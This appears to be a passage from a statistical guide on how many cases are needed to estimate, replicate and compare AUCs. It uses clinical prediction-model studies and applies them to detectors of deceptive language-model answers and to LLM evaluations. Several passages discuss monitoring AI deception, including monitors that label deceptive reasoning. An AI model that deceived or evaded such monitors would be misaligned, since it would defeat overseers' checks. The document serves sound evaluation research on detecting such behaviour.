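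Clinical researchers call this case mix. AUCs tend to be lower in populations whose members are more alike, because their predicted risks are closer together and harder to rank. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, isolated the effect by simulating populations of 100,000 people in which two measurements predicted a disease. They fitted a model in one population, where its AUC was 0.66. The same model had an AUC of 0.80 in a second population, where each measurement had the same effect on risk but one varied three times as much between people.

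The correlation between predictors also affects the AUC. When Kundu and colleagues raised it from −0.2 to 0.4 and left everything else alone, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.68. A new setting can therefore raise an AUC as well as lower it, so a higher second AUC does not prove that the system is better than its developers thought. Real validations also produce both rises and falls. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer* compares c-statistics at development and validation, and the change ranges from a rise of 0.044 to a fall of 0.290, with a median fall of 0.029.

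Case mix explained about a third of the fall in AUC in a validation of 104 cardiovascular models cited by Van Calster and colleagues. The validation used data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials, or 0.68 after adjustment for differences in patient characteristics. The rest of the fall would include optimism, selection and any real change in how the predictors relate to the outcome.

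A setting also includes the people and instruments that supply the data. In another of Van Calster and colleagues' examples, eight radiologists judged the same 100 liver scans for signs that a tumour had invaded small blood vessels, and their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. The AUC seems to change less over time than one might expect. Models that predict acute kidney injury kept AUCs of around 0.75 in later data from the same hospital system, up to 2012, although they increasingly overestimated the risk.

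### How much true AUCs vary between settings

If the true AUC differs between settings, the standard deviation τ measures this variation, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Unlike the standard error, τ does not shrink when a study recruits more cases. Researchers need many validations of the same system to estimate τ, and few systems have them.

Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, got around this by pooling information across models. They took 469 models for cardiovascular disease from a public registry. The models had 1,603 external validations in total, but the median model had only two. They treated each observed AUC as the sum of the model's average AUC, a deviation specific to the setting, and sampling error. Because a few validations of one model give little information about the size of the deviations, which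 τ measures, they estimated the distribution of τ over all 469 models. τ had a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015.

With a τ of 0.05, the 95% prediction interval for the true AUC in a new setting extends at least 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10, on either side of the average. More validations make the estimate of the average more precise, but they cannot narrow the interval beyond that. An earlier version of the study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024), gives the example of EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery. After about 50 of the model's 83 validations, the confidence interval for its average AUC was negligibly narrow if τ was assumed to be zero, but the prediction interval that allowed for heterogeneity was still wide.

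The same paper describes CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. Its first external validation gave an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87, so a hospital might reasonably have expected an AUC of at least 0.77. Eight more validations followed, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.81. The pooled AUC over all nine was 0.69, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first interval. The estimated τ was 0.09, and the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.89, which is very good.

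The first of nine validations of CRUSADE produced the highest AUC. Its confidence interval described one hospital population and left out the variation between populations, so it was not necessarily wrong. Only three of the eight later intervals overlap it, which means most of these replications failed by the overlap criterion. Yet all nine results fit a model in which the true AUC varies a good deal between populations.

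Standard methods often miss this variation. They cannot estimate τ from a single validation, so they set it to zero, and even with a few validations they tend to estimate it as zero. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested several methods by predicting each model's next AUC from its earlier ones. Intervals that ignored τ failed to contain the next AUC far too often. Fixing τ at 0.055 brought coverage close to 95%, even after one validation.

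The problem also occurs outside cardiology. *Predicting the risk of acute kidney injury in primary care* reports a pooled c-statistic of 0.864 for kidney injury within a year, with a confidence interval of 0.857 to 0.870 but a prediction interval of 0.666 to 0.953. The same model's prediction interval for risk within five years is narrower, at 0.796 to 0.872, so the heterogeneity in a model's performance can differ between tasks.

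In the running example, allowing for heterogeneity widens the prediction interval for the replication. The original setting and the new one each have a true AUC that deviates from the average, so τ² enters twice:

AUC₁ ± 1.96√(s₁² + s₂² + 2τ²)

With τ at 0.055, the interval for Replication A widens from 0.64–1.06 to 0.59–1.11, so its AUC of 0.65 is now well inside. The interval for Replication B widens from 0.63–1.07 to 0.58–1.12, but its AUC of 0.55 is still outside. The p-value for the difference rises from 0.06 to 0.13 for Replication A and from 0.007 to about 0.03 for Replication B.

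This value of τ comes from models that predict heart disease and stroke, and it may not hold for detectors of deceptive answers. Replication B would fall inside its interval if τ were above about 0.075, and the estimate for CRUSADE is higher than that. Judging B as a test in a new setting therefore requires a value for τ, which can't be estimated from just two studies. If the replication used new answers from the original source, τ is zero by design and the earlier intervals apply.

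Heterogeneity also limits what large studies can establish. If τ is 0.055, the true AUCs in two settings would differ by more than 0.05 about half the time, and by more than 0.10 about one time in five. A team that requires agreement within 0.10 would therefore fail about a fifth of systems, even if it measured every AUC perfectly.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also predicted new AUCs more accurately when they moved each model's result towards the overall average of 0.73. Luck is more likely to have raised an unusually high AUC than lowered it, even if nobody selected that AUC on purpose. If deception detectors resembled the cardiovascular models, the best forecast after one AUC of 0.85 from 20 cases per class would be about 0.77. These figures again come from cardiology, but a forecast somewhat below the original AUC is sensible whenever most comparable systems score lower.

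### Training the system again

Some replications test a new system built by the same method. Its AUC can also differ because the training data differ, and ordinary confidence intervals leave out this source of variation. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, show how to separate this variation from the sampling error of the test. They distinguish between treating a model as a finished product and treating it as one output of a process that would have produced a different model from different patients.

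Their method splits the total variance of the AUC into a part due to development and a part due to validation. It draws thousands of alternative versions of the model, each with coefficients that the development data could plausibly have produced, and scores the same test patients with each version. The variance of the resulting AUCs is the part due to development. The part due to validation is the average sampling variance of those AUCs, calculated with DeLong's formula.

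Sadatsafavi and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died, and tested it on 1,717 patients in another region, 95 of whom died. The AUC was 0.780, with an ordinary interval of 0.732 to 0.828. Including the uncertainty from development widened the interval to 0.718–0.842. Development accounted for 36% of the variance and validation for 64%, so the total standard error was about a quarter larger than the standard error from validation alone.

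The split depends on the measure and on the sample sizes. For the calibration slope, which checks whether predicted risks are too extreme, development accounted for 78% of the variance with the same patients. For the AUC, enlarging the test sample generally reduced the uncertainty much more than enlarging the development sample did. A detector with thousands of adjustable weights and a few dozen training examples could behave very differently from a regression with seven coefficients, so the 36% can't be used to estimate the split for such a detector. The method also assumes that the modelling choices were fixed in advance. In this example, it doesn't account for a search for the best result or for the variation between settings that τ measures.

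A team that retrains a detector should train it several times on different samples and report the spread of the AUCs.

### When a lower AUC is a failure

Selection and optimism inflate the original AUC. If they explain the drop, the claim of an AUC of 0.85 has failed, even though the detector is no worse than before. The replication's AUC is then the better estimate, provided that nobody selected it in turn, and a user should judge the detector by it. Averaging the two studies' AUCs would keep half the inflation. For the winner of the ten detectors above, the average would centre on 0.76, although the true AUC is 0.70.

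A change of setting is different because both AUCs may be correct. Whether the lower one counts as a failure depends on what the original team claimed. A low AUC on another dataset contradicts a claim that the detector recognises deception in general, but not a claim that it separates lies from honest answers in one dataset. Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated" after testing it in only one new setting. In particular, they say there is no scientific basis for declaring success when the new confidence interval contains the original AUC.

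The original team can use this argument to excuse any disappointing replication, because it can always point to some difference in the cases. A team can guard against that by stating in advance which settings its claim covers and how much variation it expects between them, and by publishing the AUC for each type of case. In the example of blatant and subtle lies, an AUC of 0.65 for subtle lies in both studies would show that the detector had performed consistently and that the original average had depended on easy cases.

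The most direct way to separate these causes is to test the unchanged detector on two new sets of answers, one from the original source and one from the new setting. A drop on the new answers from the original source suggests selection or optimism, while a drop only in the new setting suggests a different mix of cases. Both sets need to be large enough to detect a drop. If the first study reported an AUC of 0.85 but the true AUC at the original source is 0.70, the difference would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time in a second study with 20 cases per class.

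## How many cases does it take to estimate or confirm one AUC?

The usual answer is at least 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues suggested this minimum in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (2005), where they examined how many cases a study needs to show that a model has become worse. Their example model predicted whether the masses left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUC from 0.83 to 0.73 (80% power), a study needed 81 to 106 positive cases, depending on the scenario. They warned that some hypotheses need far more.

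The rule is therefore based on one fairly large drop and an original AUC that was already precise. *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*, an earlier version of the study, reports a standard error of 0.02 for the original AUC, based on 544 patients. If the original had come from 20 cases per class, its standard error would have been about 0.066. A fall from 0.83 to 0.73 would then be significant only about a third of the time, even if the second study had unlimited cases.

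Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, based sample size on the precision of the estimate instead. They calculated the AUCs of six published models in the records of more than two million British patients and treated these as the true values. (The models predict when an event happens, so the measure was closely related to the AUC but not identical.) They then drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events. With 100 events, over 80% of the estimates for one model fell within 5% of its true value of 0.79. Confidence intervals reached their stated coverage only as the number of events approached 200. They therefore recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

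They also describe validations done without such a minimum. One tested a model that predicts death after chest surgery on 155 patients, eight of whom died, and reported an AUC of 0.95 with an interval of 0.91 to 0.99. Another had a single event and reported an AUC of 1.00 with an interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

A fixed minimum number of events gives very different precision in different studies. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated a model with an AUC of about 0.74 in a population where half the cases were positive. The 95% interval for the AUC averaged 0.14 wide with 100 events and 100 non-events, and 0.09 wide with 200 of each. But for a model of deep vein thrombosis with an AUC of 0.82, where 22% of patients had the condition, 100 events were enough for a width of 0.09, because the AUC was higher and the 100 events came with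 361 non-events.

Snell and colleagues' stronger objection is that calibration takes more events to estimate than the AUC does. For the thrombosis model, they needed 85 events to get an interval of width 0.1 for the AUC, but 531 to estimate the calibration slope precisely. A team that will use a detector's scores as probabilities needs the larger number. The rest of this section considers only the AUC.

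### Choosing the width of the interval

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the fixed minimum with a calculation. Researchers choose how wide the 95% interval may be, assume a true AUC and a share of positives, and solve for the number of cases. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. If the AUC is 0.77 and 43% of patients deteriorate, an interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients.

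The calculation uses Newcombe's version of the variance formula. Write A for the true AUC, p for the share of positives, N for the total number of cases and S for the target standard error, which is the interval's half-width divided by 1.96. Then

S² = A(1 − A)[1 + (N/2 − 1)d] / (N²p(1 − p)), where d = (1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)

Riley and colleagues had thought it impossible to rearrange this for N, so their software searched for the answer numerically. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Closed-Form Solutions for Estimating Sample Size*, showed in May 2026 that it is an ordinary quadratic equation. With K = A(1 − A) / (S²p(1 − p)), the solution is

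N = [Kd + √(K²d² + 16K(1 − d))] / 4

The formula matched the software to within one case for 450 combinations of AUC and share of positives. Shah and colleagues had also asked several language models to do the algebra, and some gave wrong solutions, so anyone who codes the formula should check the code against a known answer.

Suppose a detector has a true AUC of 0.80, half the cases are positive, and the team wants an interval of ±0.05. Then S is 0.0255, d is 0.611 and K is about 983, so N is (601 + 606)/4, or 302 cases (151 per class). An interval of ±0.10 requires 77 cases, or about 39 per class. The table gives totals for other assumptions.

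| True AUC | Interval | 50% positive | 20% positive | 5% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ±0.10 | 105 | 164 | 547 |
| 0.7 | ±0.05 | 416 | 650 | 2,184 |
| 0.8 | ±0.10 | 77 | 119 | 397 |
| 0.8 | ±0.05 | 302 | 471 | 1,583 |
| 0.9 | ±0.10 | 41 | 63 | 208 |
| 0.9 | ±0.05 | 158 | 246 | 824 |

The figures in the last column are uncertain because they depend on the formula used. At an AUC of 0.80 with 5% positives, Newcombe's formula gives 1,583 cases (79 positive) for ±0.05. The original Hanley–McNeil formula gives about 2,230 (112 positive) because it assumes that scores vary more among positives than among negatives. The two formulas agree when the classes are balanced. When positives are rare and nobody knows how much their scores vary, it is safer to plan for about 2,200 cases.

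The right width for the interval is a matter of judgement. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) suggests a standard error of at most 0.025, which gives an interval of roughly ±0.05. Researchers often treat 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as the boundaries between weak, moderate and strong models, and an interval that narrow will usually cross only one of them. An interval of ±0.10 around 0.80 runs from 0.70 to 0.90, which is enough to show that a detector works but not how well.

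These formulas give the planned width only on average. If the observed AUC is below 0.80, as it will be about half the time, the interval will be wider than ±0.05. Lu (2021), in *Sample Size Formulas For Estimating Areas Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, therefore argues that conventional formulas give samples that are too small, and derives versions that let a team choose the probability of achieving the planned width. In this example, raising that probability from about 50% to 80% takes about 328 cases instead of 302.

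The counts also assume independent cases with known labels, so twenty rewordings of one question do not count as twenty cases. Riley and colleagues advise enlarging the sample to allow for missing data. Likewise, a team that expects to discard 5% of answers because graders disagree should divide the required number of cases by 0.95.

### Showing that the AUC exceeds a floor

A team that has set a minimum acceptable AUC can plan directly for a test against it. Pavlou and colleagues give the sample size for a one-sided test. For a 5% significance level and 80% power it is

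N = (1.645s₀ + 0.842s₁)² / [p(1 − p)(A₁ − A₀)²]

where A₀ is the floor and A₁ is the true AUC. The terms s₀ and s₁ reflect how much an estimated AUC scatters at each of those values. If the scores in both classes are roughly normal with similar spreads, s is 0.258 at an AUC of 0.70, 0.240 at 0.75, 0.217 at 0.80, 0.188 at 0.85 and 0.150 at 0.90.

With a floor of 0.70, a true AUC of 0.80 and equal classes, N is 0.369/(0.25 × 0.01), or 148 cases, which is 74 per class. The table gives the number per class for other values. Numbers per class below about 30 are rough.

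| True AUC | Floor of 0.70 | Floor of 0.75 | Floor of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 315 | – | – |
| 0.80 | 74 | 268 | – |
| 0.85 | 31 | 62 | 213 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 25 | 47 |

The number of cases needed depends most on the distance between the floor and the true AUC. In the earlier example, a safety plan that relied on the detector to catch half of all deceptive answers needed an AUC of at least 0.82. If the detector's true AUC is 0.85, showing that it exceeds that floor takes about 550 cases per class. A team that only uses the detector to choose which answers a human reads first has a floor of 0.70 and needs about 31 cases per class.

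The same formula can give the sample size needed to test whether a model's AUC has fallen below an established value. Pavlou and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts death after heart valve surgery, with an AUC of 0.77 and a death rate of 5.7%. Estimating its AUC with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 1,600 patients and 92 deaths. Detecting a fall to 0.72 with 90% power takes 3,690 patients and 211 deaths. With the traditional 100 deaths, a study could reliably detect only a fall of 0.074 or more.

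In simulations, the formula's power and error rate stayed close to their targets for benchmark AUCs up to 0.80. When the scores were strongly skewed, the standard errors it uses were up to 8% too small at AUCs up to 0.80 and up to 17% too small at 0.90. Making up for a 17% error would require about 45% more cases. Detector scores that cluster near 0 or 1 could cause this problem, so a team with pilot data should check the distribution of its scores.

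### Showing that a replication agrees with the original

Showing that two AUCs agree takes many more cases, because both have sampling error and the difference between them has to be small in both directions. Suppose the true AUC is 0.80 in both studies and the team wants to show agreement within a margin M. As before, the 90% interval for the difference has to fit between −M and M. For an 80% chance of this, M has to be at least 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.93, times the standard error of the difference. The multiplier includes 1.282 rather than 0.842 because the interval can extend past either limit, so the 20% risk of failure is split into 10% on each side.

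For a margin of 0.05, the standard error of the difference can be at most 0.0171. If the studies are equally large, each AUC then needs a standard error of 0.0121, which takes about 670 cases per class in each study, or about 2,680 cases across both. If the original study is already finished, the last column of the table shows the smallest original sample for which a replication of unlimited size would have 80% power.

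| Margin | Cases per class in each of two equal studies | Smallest usable original, cases per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 670 | 336 |
| 0.10 | 168 | 85 |
| 0.15 | 75 | 38 |

If the original study had 500 cases per class, a replication would need about 1,020 per class to establish agreement within 0.05. A replication of the deception detector's original study, which had 20 cases per class and an AUC of 0.85, could establish agreement within about 0.18 at best.

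These figures all assume that the true AUCs are identical. If they differ by 0.02, a difference few users would care about, two studies with 670 cases per class would establish agreement within 0.05 only 54% of the time. Since true AUCs often differ by more than that between settings, a test with such a narrow margin makes sense mainly for new cases from the original source.

For most teams, testing the AUC against a floor is the better plan because it takes far fewer cases. Testing for agreement with the original figure is worth the extra cases when a team needs to know whether that figure is accurate, for example because other work relies on it.

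### Planning from an original that is probably too high

Every calculation above needs an assumed AUC, and the obvious source is the original study. Riley and colleagues recommend starting from the developers' estimate, corrected for optimism, then repeating the calculation with AUCs that are, for example, 0.05 higher and lower. That range is sensible for a large, careful study but too narrow for the deception detector's 0.85, which could easily be 0.10 or more too high if it was the best of several attempts.

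Such an error does little harm when the sample size is chosen for precision. An interval of ±0.05 requires about 117 cases per class if the true AUC is 0.85, 170 if it is 0.77, 208 if it is 0.70 and 257 if it is 0.50, which is chance level. A team that plans for 0.70 will get at least the precision it wanted unless the true AUC is lower than that.

A plan to show that the AUC exceeds a floor is far more sensitive to an overestimate of the true AUC. Suppose the team takes 0.85 as the true AUC and recruits 31 cases per class to show that it exceeds 0.70. If the true AUC is 0.77, the value forecast from the cardiovascular models for such a result, the study has about a 26% chance of success. It would have needed 157 cases per class. A failure would look like evidence against the detector even though its AUC is above the floor.

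The team should base its sample size on the lowest true AUC it would consider acceptable, rather than on the original AUC or the original sample size. If it would be sorry to reject a detector with a true AUC of 0.80, it should plan for 0.80 and recruit 74 per class, whatever AUC the original study reported. If the detector turns out to be better than that, the study will have more power than planned.

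A small pilot can help estimate the share of positives and the shape of the score distribution, and Riley and colleagues allow its cases to count towards the final sample. But the team should fix the final size without regard to the pilot's AUC. If the team stops early when the AUC looks good and continues when it looks bad, the replication's AUC will be inflated too.

### When there are not enough positives

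If positives are rare but easy to identify or produce, a team can enrich the sample by including more of them than would occur naturally, which leaves the true AUC unchanged. Estimating an AUC of 0.80 with an interval of ±0.05 takes between 1,583 and 2,230 randomly chosen cases when 5% are positive, but only 302 cases when the sample is enriched to half positive.

Enrichment reduces the total number of cases needed but requires more positives, with 151 in the balanced sample compared with 79 to 112 in the random ones. If positives are scarce, the team should keep all of them and add negatives. But even with unlimited negatives, an interval of ±0.05 requires at least 73 positives if the scores are normal with equal spreads, and about 109 under the Hanley–McNeil formula. With 30 positives, the interval cannot be narrower than about ±0.08 to ±0.10.

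The extra positives also have to resemble the ones that occur naturally. If a team orders a language model to lie, the lies may be more blatant than spontaneous ones, and the AUC will then measure how well the detector catches the wrong kind of lie. Searching for positives among the answers the detector already flags is worse, because it leaves out the lies the detector misses.

The other way to collect more positives is to pool data across sites or research groups, which Riley and colleagues mention for studies that use existing data. Each site should calculate its own AUC before averaging. Mixing the raw scores would compare positives from one site with negatives from another, so the AUC could rise or fall because scores are generally higher at one site.

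Five sites with 30 cases per class would together estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within about ±0.05 if the true value were the same everywhere. If the true value varied from site to site as much as it does for cardiovascular models, the interval for the average would widen to about ±0.07. The results would also begin to show how much performance varies. Collins and colleagues recommend several validation samples with different kinds of patients for this reason, and suggest combining the results by meta-analysis.

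Neither approach is possible if a team has, say, 12 confirmed cases of deception and 200 honest answers, with no prospect of more. The team can then use Riley and colleagues' method in reverse, entering the numbers it has to calculate the expected confidence interval before it spends anything on the study. For an AUC of 0.80, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of about 0.61 to 0.91 when calculated on the logit scale.

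Such a study can still be worth publishing, because someone may later combine it with others. But it should report the AUC, the interval and the number of cases in each class without claiming that the detector has or has not replicated. Collins and colleagues likewise say that nobody should recommend or discard a prognostic model on the strength of a small validation study. Researchers often abandon these models after one poor validation, then start the cycle again with a new one.

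## How many cases does it take to compare two AI systems?

The AUCs of two detectors often differ by only a few hundredths, so comparing them takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.85 from one of 0.80 at the 5% significance level. If each detector scores its own set of answers, the team needs about 540 deceptive and 540 honest answers per detector. If both detectors score the same answers, about 220 of each can be enough.

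### Separate cases

With equal classes and a fairly large sample, the variance of an AUC is close to v/n, where n is the number of cases per class and v is Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A² from the Hanley–McNeil formula. For an AUC of 0.85, v is 0.0752, and for 0.80 it is 0.0978. The variances add when the cases are separate, and 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.842, or 2.80, standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so each system needs

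n = 7.85(v₁ + v₂) / (AUC₁ − AUC₂)²

cases per class. Here that is 7.85 × 0.173/0.0025, or about 540. The whole study would use nearly 2,200 answers.

### Shared cases

If both detectors score the same answers, their errors are related. A sample with unusually subtle lies lowers both AUCs, so the gap between them changes less than either AUC does. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* gives the example of two blood markers for heart attack, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78. Patients with a borderline level of one marker tend to have a borderline level of the other, so treating the two AUCs as independent would overstate the standard error of the gap and could hide a real difference.

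If r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, the variance of the gap is s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂. The last term is twice the covariance. The number of cases per class becomes

n = 7.85(v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)) / (AUC₁ − AUC₂)²

With r at 0.6, the term in brackets falls from 0.173 to 0.070 and n falls to 220. The study then needs 440 answers in total, a fifth as many as before.

The correlation between two AUCs differs from the correlation between the detectors' scores. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), the follow-up to Hanley and McNeil's first paper, provides a table for converting one into the other, assuming normal distributions. For AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 and equal spreads, scores that correlate at about 0.65 within each class give AUCs that correlate at about 0.6.

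*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) instead estimates the covariance from the cases themselves. In the earlier example of seven answers, the three deceptive answers outscored shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 of the honest ones on the first detector. Suppose a second detector keeps the same order within the deceptive answers and within the honest ones, but its shares are 1, 1 and 0.25. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.75. Multiplying the two detectors' distances from 0.75 for each deceptive answer, adding the products and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.0313. The same steps for the four honest answers, dividing by 4 × 3, give 0.0069.

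The covariance is the sum, 0.0382. The variances of the two AUCs are 0.0463 and 0.0694, so the AUCs correlate at 0.67 and the standard error of the difference between them is 0.20. Ignoring the covariance would have given a standard error of 0.34.

The table shows the approximate number of cases needed per class when the better system has an AUC of 0.85. If the two systems are tested on separate cases, each system needs that many per class.

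| AUCs compared | Gap | Separate cases | Shared, r = 0.3 | Shared, r = 0.6 | Shared, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.02 | 3,130 | 2,200 | 1,260 | 630 |
| 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.05 | 540 | 380 | 220 | 110 |
| 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.10 | 150 | 110 | 65 | 35 |

Separate confidence intervals are most misleading when both systems are tested on the same cases, because the intervals don't account for the covariance between the two AUCs. With 220 shared cases per class, observed AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 have plain 95% intervals of 0.81 to 0.89 and 0.76 to 0.84. These intervals overlap, but if the correlation between the AUCs is 0.6, the paired test gives p ≈ 0.005. The intervals would just touch if the AUCs differed by 0.078, which would give p ≈ 0.00001. For independent studies, the p-value at which the intervals just touched was 0.006.

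*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) makes this mistake when it compares four hallucination detectors on the same 200 questions and concludes from their overlapping intervals that no winner can be identified. The conclusion may still be right, because the smaller class had only 5 to 12 cases, so even a paired test would have had little power.

### Planning from pilot data

Few teams know r before they start. *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) presents a free web tool that estimates the sample size from a pilot instead. The pilot must contain each case's true label and both systems' scores. The tool draws N cases from the pilot with replacement, so N can exceed the number of pilot cases, and runs DeLong's paired test on them. It repeats this many times, and the share of p-values below 0.05 is the estimated power. The user raises N until the power reaches 80%. If the main study will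 have a different share of positives, the tool can weight the draws to match.

Their example compares SICULA, a machine-learning model that predicts death among intensive-care patients, with an established score called SAPS-II. The developers had reported AUCs of 0.85 and 0.78. In the pilot, which used more recent patients, the AUCs were 0.82 and 0.80. The program calculated a recommended sample size of 590 patients, assuming that 20% would die. That is a small sample for a gap of 0.02. By the normal approximation, it would be enough only if the two AUCs correlated at about 0.95 or the gap before rounding was larger.

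Without a pilot, the user enters the expected average and spread of each system's scores, and the correlation between the two sets of scores. For AUCs of 0.81 and 0.78, the program recommended 770 patients. This assumes the default correlation of 0.9 between the two systems' predictions, which is plausible for two models that use similar hospital records but optimistic for two detectors that work differently. With a correlation of 0.6, the same comparison would need roughly 2,100 patients.

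The gap observed in a pilot is worth using only if the pilot is fairly large, because the resampling treats that gap as the true one. With 20 shared cases per class and r at 0.6, a pilot could show a gap anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.17 when the true gap is 0.05. A team with a pilot that small should use it only for a cautious estimate of the correlation, and should choose a gap that would change its decision.

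### Several versions of one prompt

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a good starting point for the problems particular to AI systems. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats an evaluation's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so that ordinary methods for experiments apply. His formulas are for averages such as accuracy, but the reasoning carries over to AUCs. In his main planning example, two models answer the same questions, and detecting a three-percentage-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. He concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

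The 969 questions have to be independent, and many evaluations contain groups of related ones. A team may reword each prompt ten times, or ask several questions about one passage. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding to the usual variance the products of the deviations for every two scores in the same cluster. If every cluster has m cases and any two of them correlate at ρ, each case has m − 1 partners, and the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

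1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a team has 200 deceptive answers, from ten rewordings of each of 20 prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 200 answers carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. More rewordings would hardly help, because with a ρ of 0.5 no prompt can count for more than two independent answers.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The last two columns of the table follow from his ratios and are rough because real clusters vary in size.

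| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correlation varies so much between benchmarks that a team should estimate it from its own data. When two detectors score the same answers, the team should take the difference between their results on each variant and use the correlation of those differences between variants as ρ. This may be smaller than the correlation in either detector's results.

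For an AUC, the simplest remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, with all their variants and both detectors' scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases are not independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Resampling whole prompts also works when a prompt produces both an honest and a deceptive answer. If the prompt's topic raises both scores, the effects partly cancel in the AUC, so a design effect calculated separately for each class is too large.

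### Outputs that change between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which adds a second source of random error. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Averaging K answers per question divides only the second part by K. In one of his examples, with 198 questions and two models, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

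*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts for many pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. In paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 12 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging several answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps more after pairing because pairing has already removed most of the error from the choice of questions.

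Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose its most likely output each time, which takes less computation than averaging repeated answers. Miller advises against it unless the model will run that way in use. In one of his examples, the resulting variance is three times the smallest that averaging could achieve, because a question the model would answer correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

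Averaging needs more care with an AUC, because averaging a detector's scores can raise it. A detector that asks a language model to rate each answer may give a different score on every run, and the average of ten scores ranks cases better than a single score does. Suppose the single-run AUC is 0.80, the scores are normal, and half of their variance within each class is random variation between runs. The AUC of the ten-run average would then be about 0.87. A team that averaged ten runs of its own detector but ran a rival once would find a gap of about 0.07 even if the two detectors were identical. Each detector should run in the test as it would in use. The team can reduce the noise in a single-run AUC, without changing what it measures, by calculating an AUC for each run and averaging the AUCs.

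If the randomness comes from the model under test, several answers to one prompt form a cluster, so ten answers to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent cases.

### Graders that make mistakes

Somebody has to decide which answers are deceptive, and that is often another language model. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled deceptive are honest, a share b of those labelled honest are deceptive, and the mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores within each true class. The AUC measured against these labels is

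0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

where A is the AUC against the true labels. If a and b are both 10%, an AUC of 0.85 falls to 0.78 and one of 0.80 falls to 0.74. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, and the number of shared cases needed per class rises from 220 to about 450 if r is still 0.6.

A bigger sample cannot correct mistakes that favour one detector. If the grader and one detector use the same language model, they may misjudge the same answers, and the detector gets credit for agreeing with a wrong label. People should check a random sample of labels from each class without seeing any scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge, but they aimed to certify that a failure rate is below a limit, which is simpler than comparing two AUCs.

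Missing labels can also bias a comparison. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes responses that its monitor could not label, including those cut off before the model finished reasoning. If long deceptive reasoning is more likely to be cut off, the remaining cases are not a random sample. The paper reports an AUC only when each class has at least ten responses, which is a sensible minimum for reporting one but far too few for comparing detectors.

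### Many systems at once

Ten detectors make 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten had the same true AUC, uncorrected 5% tests would produce at least one significant difference more than half the time. Holm's method prevents this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

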